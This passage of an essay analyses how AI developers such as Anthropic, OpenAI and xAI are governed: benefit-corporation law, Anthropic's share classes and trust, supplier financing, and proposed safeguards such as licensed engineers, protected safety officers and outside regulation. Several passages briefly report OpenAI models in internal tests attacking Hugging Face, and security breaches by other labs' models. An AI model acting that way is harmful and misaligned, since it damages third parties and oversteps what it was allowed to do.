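Nevada's law is stricter than Delaware's in several ways. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* requires directors to consider employees, customers, the community and the environment as well as shareholders. The company must report to its shareholders every year and assess its general public benefit against an outside standard. To give up its benefit corporation status, it needs the votes of two thirds of the shares in every class, including classes that normally cannot vote. Holders of just over a third of any one class can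 therefore block the change.

Assuming xAI followed the law, at least two thirds of every class of shareholders agreed to the change. A high threshold protects a mission only if enough shareholders want to keep that mission, and investors have little reason to keep a duty that might reduce their returns. Like Delaware, Nevada gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against directors for neglecting them.

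Leaving public-benefit status is easier in Delaware, which abolished its supermajority requirement in 2020, according to Glover and Korn. The board can now propose the change and a simple majority of the voting shares can approve it, unless the charter requires more. OpenAI would also need its nonprofit's consent to change the mission statement in its charter.

In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced it was acquiring xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes the parent simply as "a Texas corporation".

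### Does the status change what companies do?

The MPower ruling concerns what directors are legally allowed to do, so it is weak evidence about whether they behave differently at PBCs. A good test would compare PBCs with similar ordinary companies facing the same choice, such as whether to delay a product after a worrying test result.

AI developers are poor subjects for such a test because there are few of them and both OpenAI and Anthropic have added other safeguards to the basic PBC form. The security breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can't show whether PBC status makes such failures rarer. Comparing xAI before and after May 2024 would not help much, because it was a new company and its practices might have changed anyway.

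The best argument for the public-benefit form is that it protects directors who already want to be careful. At a 1% risk, directors of an ordinary company who wanted to delay the model would have to argue that caution was profitable, and a colleague could use the testers' figures to show that it was not. Directors of a public-benefit corporation can say openly that they are protecting strangers, and they have a better answer to an investor who says the law requires them to maximise profit. The form can therefore weaken investors' influence even if no case ever reaches court.

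A public mission may also help a developer recruit people who care about it. Such employees are hard to replace, and they can refuse to work on an unsafe release or object when managers ignore the mission. This benefit is plausible, but OpenAI's history gives it only limited support. In 2023 most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain reports significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, including the head of safety systems, who announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. People leave jobs for many reasons, but a mission that attracts cautious researchers may not keep them.

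Neither benefit lasts if investors can replace the directors who want to be careful. Delaware's PBC law keeps the ordinary rules for electing directors. Unless a company limits its investors' votes some other way, a board that gave up $5 billion for safety could lose its seats at the next annual meeting.

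## Do limits on investors' votes protect safety decisions at Anthropic?

If Anthropic's board gave up $5 billion to make a model safer, public shareholders could not vote the board out. The company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, but the class of shares it sold to the public carries less than half of the general shareholder vote. Seven of the founders hold the rest through one special share, and a trust elects most of the directors.

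Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not think being a public benefit corporation was enough. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose directors who would take its mission seriously.

These arrangements limit investors' power to hire and dismiss, the second of the six channels of influence. They do much less to limit influence through pay, budgets or the threat to withdraw money, and Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and the infrastructure that supplies it.

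### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
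| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds the only share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder proposals. An investor who buys a tenth of all Class A shares gets 4.99% of that vote, a tenth of the 49.9% held by the whole class. If every Class A shareholder voted against the founders' special share, they would still lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the filing's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

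The founders hold more than 50.1% of the votes, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, so there must be roughly 17 billion shares in all. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of these as non-voting shares. That leaves at most 11.4 billion Class A shares, of which the seven founders own about 15%. This adds around 7 points to their share of the votes, for a total of roughly 57%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

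The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that an eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group. If a majority of the group cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Outsiders therefore have the most influence when the founders are split, because an investor with a tenth of Class A would then control a tenth of the whole vote.

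### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five positions, four of which were filled at the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

Trustees choose their own colleagues by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. This gives the company a chance to object, but not a veto. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and that Anthropic has used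 the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Amodei, whom the trust's directors oversee, therefore learns in advance who might join the trust.

The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees' character matters a great deal because they neither lose money if the share price falls after a delay nor gain any from being careful.

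The trust has a majority of four seats on the seven-member board, but filling one of them requires an additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trustees fully control only three. If that seat were left empty, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three whom the founders can elect.

Before the listing, the trust similarly went for months without the board majority it had a right to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that a director elected by the trust resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. The board then had six members, three of them elected by the trust, and the charter of the time let the chief executive break a tie. No investor caused the vacancy, and the trustees could have ended it by agreeing on a candidate.

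### Who could stop a release

If Anthropic's testers asked for six more months to study a new model and Dario Amodei wanted to release it now, the trustees could not directly overrule him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors.

A Wall Street Journal article from just before the filing, published in the Swiss magazine Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. This probably overstates what the trustees can do themselves. Under the charter that applied before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops assumes this was meant to let the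 trust's directors prevent a step the trustees disliked.

The board would therefore make the decision, if it reached the board. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus that gives the board the final decision on a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has explicit power to halt a release.

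The trust is better suited to choosing careful directors in advance than to stopping a particular model. Replacing directors takes time, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. Replacing them is also a drastic step, like the dismissal of Sam Altman that OpenAI's board had to reverse in 2023. And because the trustees work outside the company, they might not know about the testers' request.

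In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees is known mainly for technical work on AI safety, which supports his conclusion. They may still be good at judging whether managers are telling them the truth. OpenAI's board thought it could not rely on its managers to do so.

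### Can investors still end the trust?

Investors probably can no longer end the trust without the founders' support, although the original design gave them that power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. This was a "failsafe" to protect shareholders' interests. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful and the trust gained experience.

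The lawyers did not give the percentages. The following year, the essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If Amazon, Google and a few funds had held enough votes to abolish the trust, it would have controlled the board only as long as they allowed it to.

In May 2026 Fried and Reiter wrote that a supermajority of shareholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They called this a "kill switch" and approved of it, arguing that trustees are less likely to do something reckless if they know investors can dismiss them. The kill switch was not in the company's charter. According to loops, the charter allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one only if the trust consented, so any power to override the trustees had to come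 from the trust agreement.

The listing changed who holds the votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. The cover of the S-1 summarises the rights of each class and lists no separate power for outside investors to overrule the trust. The exact conditions depend on the trust agreement, but suppose ending the trust took two thirds of the general vote. Outside investors could not reach that level alone, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. The founders would start with 50.1% and need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they already own.

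The executives whom the trust's directors supervise have therefore replaced investors worried about their returns as the people best placed to end the trust. Fried and Reiter's argument still partly applies, since trustees who expect the founders to abolish the trust will also hesitate to take drastic action. But they may hesitate even when the founders are themselves being reckless.

The employees' vote could be a real check on the founders, who cannot act without them. But staff may side with the chief executive, as most of OpenAI's did in 2023. Anthropic's employees also lose their Class E shares if they join a rival, according to Rijo, so those who do so in protest at a safety decision give up their vote on the trust's future.

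Outsiders can at least examine the rules now. The trust agreement was still secret in early October, when loops argued that the public had a right to see it. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its S-1 on 26 October. The company blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the prices it pays for chips.

### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then hold the whole general vote, and an investor with a tenth of the Class A shares would have a tenth of the votes.

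Investors still could not take over the board quickly. Its members would serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. The trust's share has no expiry date, and the trust would continue to elect the majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic from that point.

The founders' departure could also leave the trust most exposed to investors when it has the most power within the company. If the trust agreement counts general votes, investors now need the founders' consent to end the trust, but they could end it alone once the Class F share is gone. Outside investors' votes may also grow over the years, because partners' Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

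Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the trust's share will end up with someone who does not support its mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But directors may give that benefit little weight, so this requirement is a weak substitute for trustees who care about it.

### Suppliers without votes

In the Rowan example, an investor controlled a clinic through contracts without owning any of it. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest suppliers, have contracts to sell it computing power and also own stock in it that they cannot vote. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that after the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%.

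Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Google paid about $10 billion, the chip company AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, about $1 billion. Nvidia, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC paid the remaining $12.5 billion or so. The public offering raised about $81 billion before the banks used their option to buy extra shares, so the seven companies supplied almost a quarter of the $107 billion total.

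Google and AMD had already agreed to provide $12.5 billion of this money if Anthropic met certain conditions. Their purchases turned these promises into cash that Anthropic can spend freely, so in this respect the sale made Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers. Google has $10 billion of conditional funding left to provide, and AMD has up to $2.5 billion.

The spending commitments are far larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the first filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. An amended filing a week later put total computing commitments, including these leases, at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

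Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Paying for the commitments would take 13 years of such revenue, even if the company had no other costs. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than that annual figure. The company can meet its commitments only if it grows quickly or keeps raising money.

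How much this matters for safety depends on how long a delay lasts. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, enough to cover about 20 months of payments at the current rate. A six-month delay that cost $5 billion would hurt the company but not endanger it. A two-year halt to new models could endanger it, because customers would move to rivals while payments of nearly $6 billion a month continued. Even directors who cared only about the mission might oppose such a halt, on the grounds that a bankrupt developer could not serve that mission.

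Loans from suppliers would help Anthropic survive a halt but leave it with growing debt. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips. The notes never pay out cash, and interest is added to the debt every quarter at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues the notes during what the contract calls a breach period. Over five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Rowan's doctors were in a similar position when they borrowed the management fee from the company that charged it.

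Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If a safety delay left revenue just short of a target, Anthropic would lose both sales and access to that funding, even if no one at Google had asked for a faster release. Anthropic has blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it could lose to a delay and still meet them.

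Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has ever used them to apply pressure. Suppliers also have reasons not to use them, since a chip company that pushed Anthropic into default would lose one of its largest customers. Google's interests are especially mixed because it competes with Anthropic and might win customers if a Claude model came out late. The contracts put more pressure on Anthropic to keep growing than to release any particular model, and limiting investors' votes does not reduce that pressure.

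### The share price reaches insiders

Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares, which lowers the price for everyone who still owns them. At most listed companies, directors worry about this partly because angry shareholders might replace them. Anthropic's directors have less reason to fear being replaced, but many of the people who advise them own shares in the company.

*SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a report that company insiders must file about their trades, shows how much Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has at stake in the share price. On 27 November he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them the same day for $75 million. Such sales are ordinary after a listing, and they reduce his exposure. He kept about 2 million shares and options on 11.1 million more, so if the price fell by 10% from $90, he would lose about $118 million on paper.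 A finance chief helps to set budgets, including those for safety work, and some people in that position very likely think about the share price at times.

The founders have more at stake. At the offer price of $83, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. For a founder who keeps the pledge, a 10% fall in the share price would mean a personal loss of $400 million and $1.6 billion less for the causes they support. Anthropic's charitable fund, which held shares worth about $70 billion at the offer price, would lose $7 billion. As with the OpenAI Foundation, a founder could see the fall as a loss to good causes rather than to themselves, which may make it a more persuasive reason to release a model.

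Unlike founders, employees and most directors, the trustees own no shares, so they have no financial stake in the share price. This is the trust's clearest advantage over those groups.

### DeepMind asked after the sale

DeepMind, a London AI company, sought independence from Google after Google had already taken full control by buying it in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, including one used by nonprofits, and argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that May. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group.

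The order of events explains much of the difference. Google had bought every share before the talks and would have had to give up power for nothing. Anthropic's founders set their limits while investors were competing to buy in, and each investor could accept the limits or not invest. A developer that wants such limits has to adopt them while it has more bargaining power than the buyers of its shares.

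DeepMind's failure to gain legal independence from Google does not show that independence would have led to safer decisions. Even with its own legal structure, DeepMind would have depended on Google for money and computing power. Anthropic has the legal independence that DeepMind wanted, and it too relies on Google for some of its computing power.

### Founders as guardians

The best case for founder control is that the founders can prevent a cautious decision from being reversed. OpenAI's board lacked its staff's support when it dismissed Sam Altman, but Anthropic's founders would probably keep their staff's support if they delayed a model. No group of shareholders could vote them out at the next annual meeting, and they could turn away a buyer who planned to close the safety team. They also know much more about the models than a part-time trustee does.

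The Class F share also lets the founders give away money while keeping control. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could part with 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. Owners who meant to keep all their shares would have a stronger financial reason to hurry.

Investors do not seem to mind much when founders keep control through such arrangements. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns are not evidence about safety, because a company can reward its shareholders while putting everyone else at risk.

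Critics can answer that the limits only move the conflict of interest inside the company. The same objection applies to lawyers who own their firms, but it is stronger at Anthropic because founders have no professional licence to lose. Popular AI makes the related point that power is concentrated, because a small group's views on safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years and neither customers nor shareholders can do much about it.

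In principle, the four directors whom the trust elects could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei, a founder, as chief executive. But if Mowshowitz is right about the filing, the founders and employees could respond by voting together to overrule the trust, so the employees would not have to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did.

The founders also face pressures other than money. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Founders who believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead have a reason to release early, and limits on investors' votes cannot remove it. According to Mowshowitz, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will not otherwise slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

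## Which professional safeguards could work at an AI developer?

Anthropic's founders could delay a model without losing control of the company, but they have no professional licence that they could lose for releasing one too soon. Lawyers, doctors and auditors have such licences, and some of the safeguards in their professions would be hard to copy without them.

### How a safety team differs from a law firm

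Testers who ask for two more months to study a new model resemble Alder's lawyers when Kestrel wanted every case settled by the end of June. But Alder's lawyers know their 300 clients by name, and each client can ask questions, refuse the offer or complain to a regulator. The people a dangerous model might hurt are mostly strangers to the developer, such as patients in a hospital that hackers shut down. This strengthens the case for protecting the testers' judgment, since the patients cannot protect themselves. It also makes the protection harder to enforce, because people don't complain about a decision they never heard of.

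Like safety staff at an AI developer, auditors and structural engineers protect people who did not hire them, which makes them a closer match than lawyers. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, gives the example of a Kansas City hotel walkway that collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. An engineer who had approved an unsafe change argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the work. The profession's conduct committee held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma thinks somebody at an AI developer should likewise be responsible for a whole product, from the training data to the safety tests.

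An engineer's seal is credible because the engineer, like the pharmacists in the European case, can lose the right to practise. Staff at AI developers face no such penalty, and many hold shares in the company. Restricting ownership to insiders would therefore give power to people whose incentives are much like an investor's.

No disciplinary body can question a manager who overrules the testers. A state attorney general can sue, as California's did after the Hugging Face attack, but a lawsuit comes after the damage. Any safeguard that relies on investigating misconduct would need a new regulator or new powers for an existing one.

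Standards are also less settled in AI, where there is no textbook rule for how long to study a model that has behaved oddly. This is less of an obstacle to professional safeguards than it seems. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that the law should treat an occupation as a profession if its work requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and serves a vital function in society. On this view, doctors and lawyers get special treatment partly because competent practitioners disagree. Choi doubts that people who build AI models meet these criteria, since experts may come to agree on much of their work. His other reason was that AI was not yet an essential service, though this has weakened as AI has spread.

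Sharma adds that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Still, interference is harder to prove when standards are unsettled. If nobody can say whether the testers needed two months, an owner who gets the time cut to two weeks has broken no clear rule. Many legal settlements are just as hard to fault, so law and AI differ only in degree on this point.

AI developers need much more capital than law firms do. Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 raised about $107 billion. If only 10,000 employees had been allowed to buy, they would have had to invest an average of about $10.7 million each. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that hoped to fund itself with donations, but it could not raise enough (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*). A full ban on outside ownership may slow a law firm's growth, but it would deprive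 an AI developer of most of its computing power.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

Sharma wants to remove several of these differences by making AI engineering a licensed profession. Under her plan, a federal board would license the people who build commercial AI products, oversee technical and ethical standards, and punish engineers who break them. Victims, including those who had never dealt with the company, could also sue engineers for malpractice.

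Investors could still own AI developers under this plan. The protection would come from engineers, who could refuse an order to skip a test because they might lose their licence if they obeyed. Sharma compares them to doctors, writing that a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if the doctor would have to compromise the patients' care.

The hospital studies suggest that this protection is weaker than it sounds, since licensed doctors and nurses did not prevent the harm that staff cuts probably caused. Similarly, an owner could halve the number of testers without asking any engineer to break a rule.

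One objection Sharma takes seriously is that professions use licences to keep out competitors. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She replies that even harsh critics of licensing accept it where customers cannot judge quality, and that the board could have equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers.

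Another objection is that professions discipline their own members too lightly, partly because state medical boards lack money and staff. Sharma would fund the federal board properly and let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce its standards. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the self-government that was supposed to make a profession quicker and better informed than a regulator.

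The time needed to write a standard is a bigger problem. Sharma's model of a good standard is the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which took thousands of experts six years to write. An AI manual that took as long would describe models no longer in use. She accepts that creating the profession could take years. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, Schneier (2024) wrote of the idea, "I'm not sure it's feasible today."

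Sharma's plan would also not require licences for research, because researchers in a laboratory are not building products for the public. This gap became more important after she wrote, when OpenAI models in internal tests attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A licence limited to commercial products might not have covered the people running those models.

Malpractice law could even slow improvement. Choi explains that a jury in a malpractice case may ask only whether a professional departed from customary practice. This rule protects a careful engineer from a jury that misunderstands the science. But if every developer gives its testers two weeks, that becomes the custom, and an engineer who follows it has a good defence even if two weeks is too short.

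### Five safeguards compared

A developer or a legislature could adopt other safeguards without first creating a profession. The table lists five of them and the channels of influence each would close.

| Safeguard | What it would require | Closest existing arrangement | Channels it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership ban | Only people who work on AI at the company may own shares | OpenAI before 2019, when it was purely a nonprofit | All six for outside shareholders, but none for lenders and suppliers |
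| Cap on outside votes | Outsiders may take most of the profits but hold less than half the votes | Anthropic's share classes; the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors | Hiring and dismissal of directors |
| Vetting of large owners | A regulator approves each large stake and can force a sale | None at either company | Hiring and dismissal, but only by owners who fail the test |
| Duty not to interfere | The law forbids owners to press for a particular safety judgment | None for owners; OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety issues | Direct instruction, and some uses of pay and budgets |
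| Protected safety officer | A named person reports safety disputes to a regulator and is safe from dismissal without good cause | The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose known powers include no such duty to report | Dismissal of the officer, and orders that the officer learns about |

### An ownership ban

The obvious objection to a ban on outside ownership is that it would slow AI developers down. Its supporters could answer that a ban on every developer would slow them all equally, so none would lose to a less careful rival. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a milder version, in which a federal regulator charters AI developers and allows only certain structures. They accept that reducing the risk of human extinction may justify slower innovation, but point out that developers could avoid such a rule by moving abroad.

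A ban on outside shareholders might also replace the influence of voting investors with that of lenders and suppliers, who set their terms in private. A developer would still need chips, and would have to rent them or buy them with borrowed money. The Rowan clinic had no outside shareholders, yet the company that managed and financed it could replace its owner.

### A cap on outside votes

A cap hinders fundraising much less, since Anthropic raised its $107 billion while keeping outside investors in a minority. Some evidence also suggests that companies can do well when investors do not control them. Nonprofit foundations own many businesses in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these businesses generally perform about as well as ordinary companies, often with somewhat less risk. Research on their social effects is scarcer but suggests that they do at least as well as other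 companies. These studies cover ordinary industries, so they are weak evidence about a developer that must keep raising huge sums to stay competitive.

The main objection to a cap is that it leaves power with insiders, who may own billions of dollars in shares and answer to nobody. One way to address this is to give some of the votes to people other than investors and founders.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies, suggests giving workers some control over them. In Germany, workers' representatives sit on company boards. When the American biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees a class of shares with ten votes each. If every other share has one vote, employees with just over 9% of the stock can outvote everyone else. An AI developer could issue similar shares so that its staff could protect a colleague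 who asked for two more months of safety testing.

Whether they would do so is uncertain. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees often lack the necessary information and may not act in the public interest when a small elite stands to make a fortune. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, when many of them had money at stake. The Project wants support staff, as well as star engineers, to have a voice. This might help, because people with fewer shares lose less from a delay. But if votes come with shares, as at Ginkgo, the employees who would lose the most from a delay also have the most votes.

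Seats for outsiders would avoid this problem. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a council of experts and members of the public with a seat on the board, or a "golden share" that lets an outside organisation block specific violations of the company's mission. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that the government could appoint one or a few directors, who would give regulators information and some influence without control. A single director could not outvote the others, but could tell a regulator that the board had refused the testers' request. They also warn that governments may want powerful AI for military use, in which case their director might vote for faster development.

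### Vetting large owners

If the English test for law firms applied to Anthropic, a regulator would have to approve Amazon and Google as owners, because each owns more than 10% of the stock. Both would very likely pass, since the test does not screen out impatient owners. Their influence comes mostly from contracts for computing power, not votes.

A test designed for AI could also cover those contracts, as Arizona's does for companies that take a share of a law firm's revenue. A regulator could read the revenue targets that Anthropic has blacked out of its contract with Google, and require that a target be postponed whenever the developer delays a model for safety reasons. This vetting would be more useful for showing a regulator where the pressure on a developer comes from than for keeping out bad owners.

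The check would also cost little, because a frontier developer has few very large shareholders. But if the regulator had never refused anyone, the public might trust the check more than it should.

### A duty not to interfere

England forbids nonlawyer owners from causing a lawyer to breach a professional duty. Copying this rule for AI would achieve little, because testers have no professional duty to breach. A rule closer to Arizona's, which forbids interference itself, would work better. It could bar shareholders, lenders and suppliers from demanding a model's release before the tests are finished, or from making funding conditional on such a release.

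However, investors have good reasons to ask when a product will be ready, and a vague law could make them afraid to ask. Such a law would also be hard to enforce, because an investor who says that next year's funding depends on this year's revenue may want to rush a model or may just be describing the budget.

Oregon's law on medical practices lists decisions on which a management company may not have the final say, such as staffing levels and time with patients. An AI law could do the same for the number of testers, the computing power reserved for safety tests and the release date. Investors could ask about these decisions but not make them, and a regulator could check contracts for clauses that let investors make them. The law would not stop directors from cutting the testing budget themselves because they had guessed what investors wanted.

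### A protected safety officer

Law firms in England and Arizona must have an officer or compliance lawyer who reports breaches, but a firm controlled by an investor can often remove that person. An AI developer's safety officer would need better protection from removal.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024), an article in *Lawfare*, describes the internal group that reviewed the risks of OpenAI's models. At the time, the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. The members changed every year and had no protection from removal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied on people the chief executive had chosen for its information.

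Caputo borrows a remedy from American agencies that the president does not directly control. The leaders of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. The agency funds itself with interest on the securities it owns, so Congress cannot threaten its budget. Caputo would similarly have an AI developer's board confirm its safety staff, protect them from removal, and pay them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

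A reserve fund could protect a safety team from budget pressure, which the other safeguards barely address. If the team cost $200 million a year, a reserve of $1 billion would pay for it for five years, even if investors objected. But the team would also need computing power for its tests, and if it had to ask managers for that, they could still slow its work without dismissing anyone.

Caputo's staff would report to the board. A duty to report to a regulator as well would help when the board itself wanted to release the model. The officer would not need settled standards for what counts as a breach, because they would not have to decide who was right. It would be enough to report that the testers asked for two months and got two weeks, and the regulator could then ask the company why.

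An officer can report only what colleagues reveal or recognise. OpenAI staff did not understand the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, and an officer might not have understood them either. Managers who disliked the reports could also stop inviting the officer to meetings. Other employees would therefore need protection when they passed on a concern. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some of them, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

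Caputo admits that independent safety staff would slow decisions and take resources from useful products. These drawbacks are real but much smaller than those of an ownership ban. The officer could also be in place long before a licensed profession existed.

### A safety committee on every board

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who are all experts in the subject. They model it on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts, includes a financial expert and handles complaints about accounting. The safety committee would keep up with AI's risks, recommend safety rules to the board and require regular audits. They accept that this would cost young companies money they need for building models.

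Anthropic's safety and risk committee falls short of Fan and Nguyen's proposal because it has only two members, and neither is known for work on AI safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, a power Fan and Nguyen do not explicitly give the committee they propose.

Fan and Nguyen's proposal has two weaknesses. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors in startups, might publish the list of possible committee members. That would let the investors' trade body influence who checks the companies they invest in. Fan and Nguyen also say that the committee would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". A committee that served only shareholders would have had to advise against the six-month delay in the earlier example, because the delay cost them more than it saved them.

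Caputo thinks independent oversight does not work if it exists only at board level. His argument complements Fan and Nguyen's, because expert directors would know what to ask and protected staff would be freer to answer honestly.

### The case for outside regulation

Many people think that none of these arrangements can be the main safeguard. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. It also called for compulsory independent audits, because voluntary ones reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

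Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman, made the same argument in November, when she and two colleagues outlined the SAFE AI Act. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The best argument for this position is that a careful structure at one developer does not restrain its competitors. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is about 4.9%. If one developer became perfectly safe, that chance would fall only to about 3.9%, and perhaps less far if customers and engineers moved to its rivals. A law that halved the risk at all five would reduce it to about 2.5%.

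McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that unusual structures may "lull regulators into a false sense of security". A government might leave a developer alone because it has a trust or a nonprofit parent, and find out too late that neither could stop a dangerous release. Their own proposal, lighter regulation for companies with better governance, carries some of this risk. They say it makes sense only if a structure actually discourages bad risks, and they think it is too early to tell whether the mix of nonprofit and for-profit that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried does so.

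*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three detailed proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also hold developers liable for some harm to third parties and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

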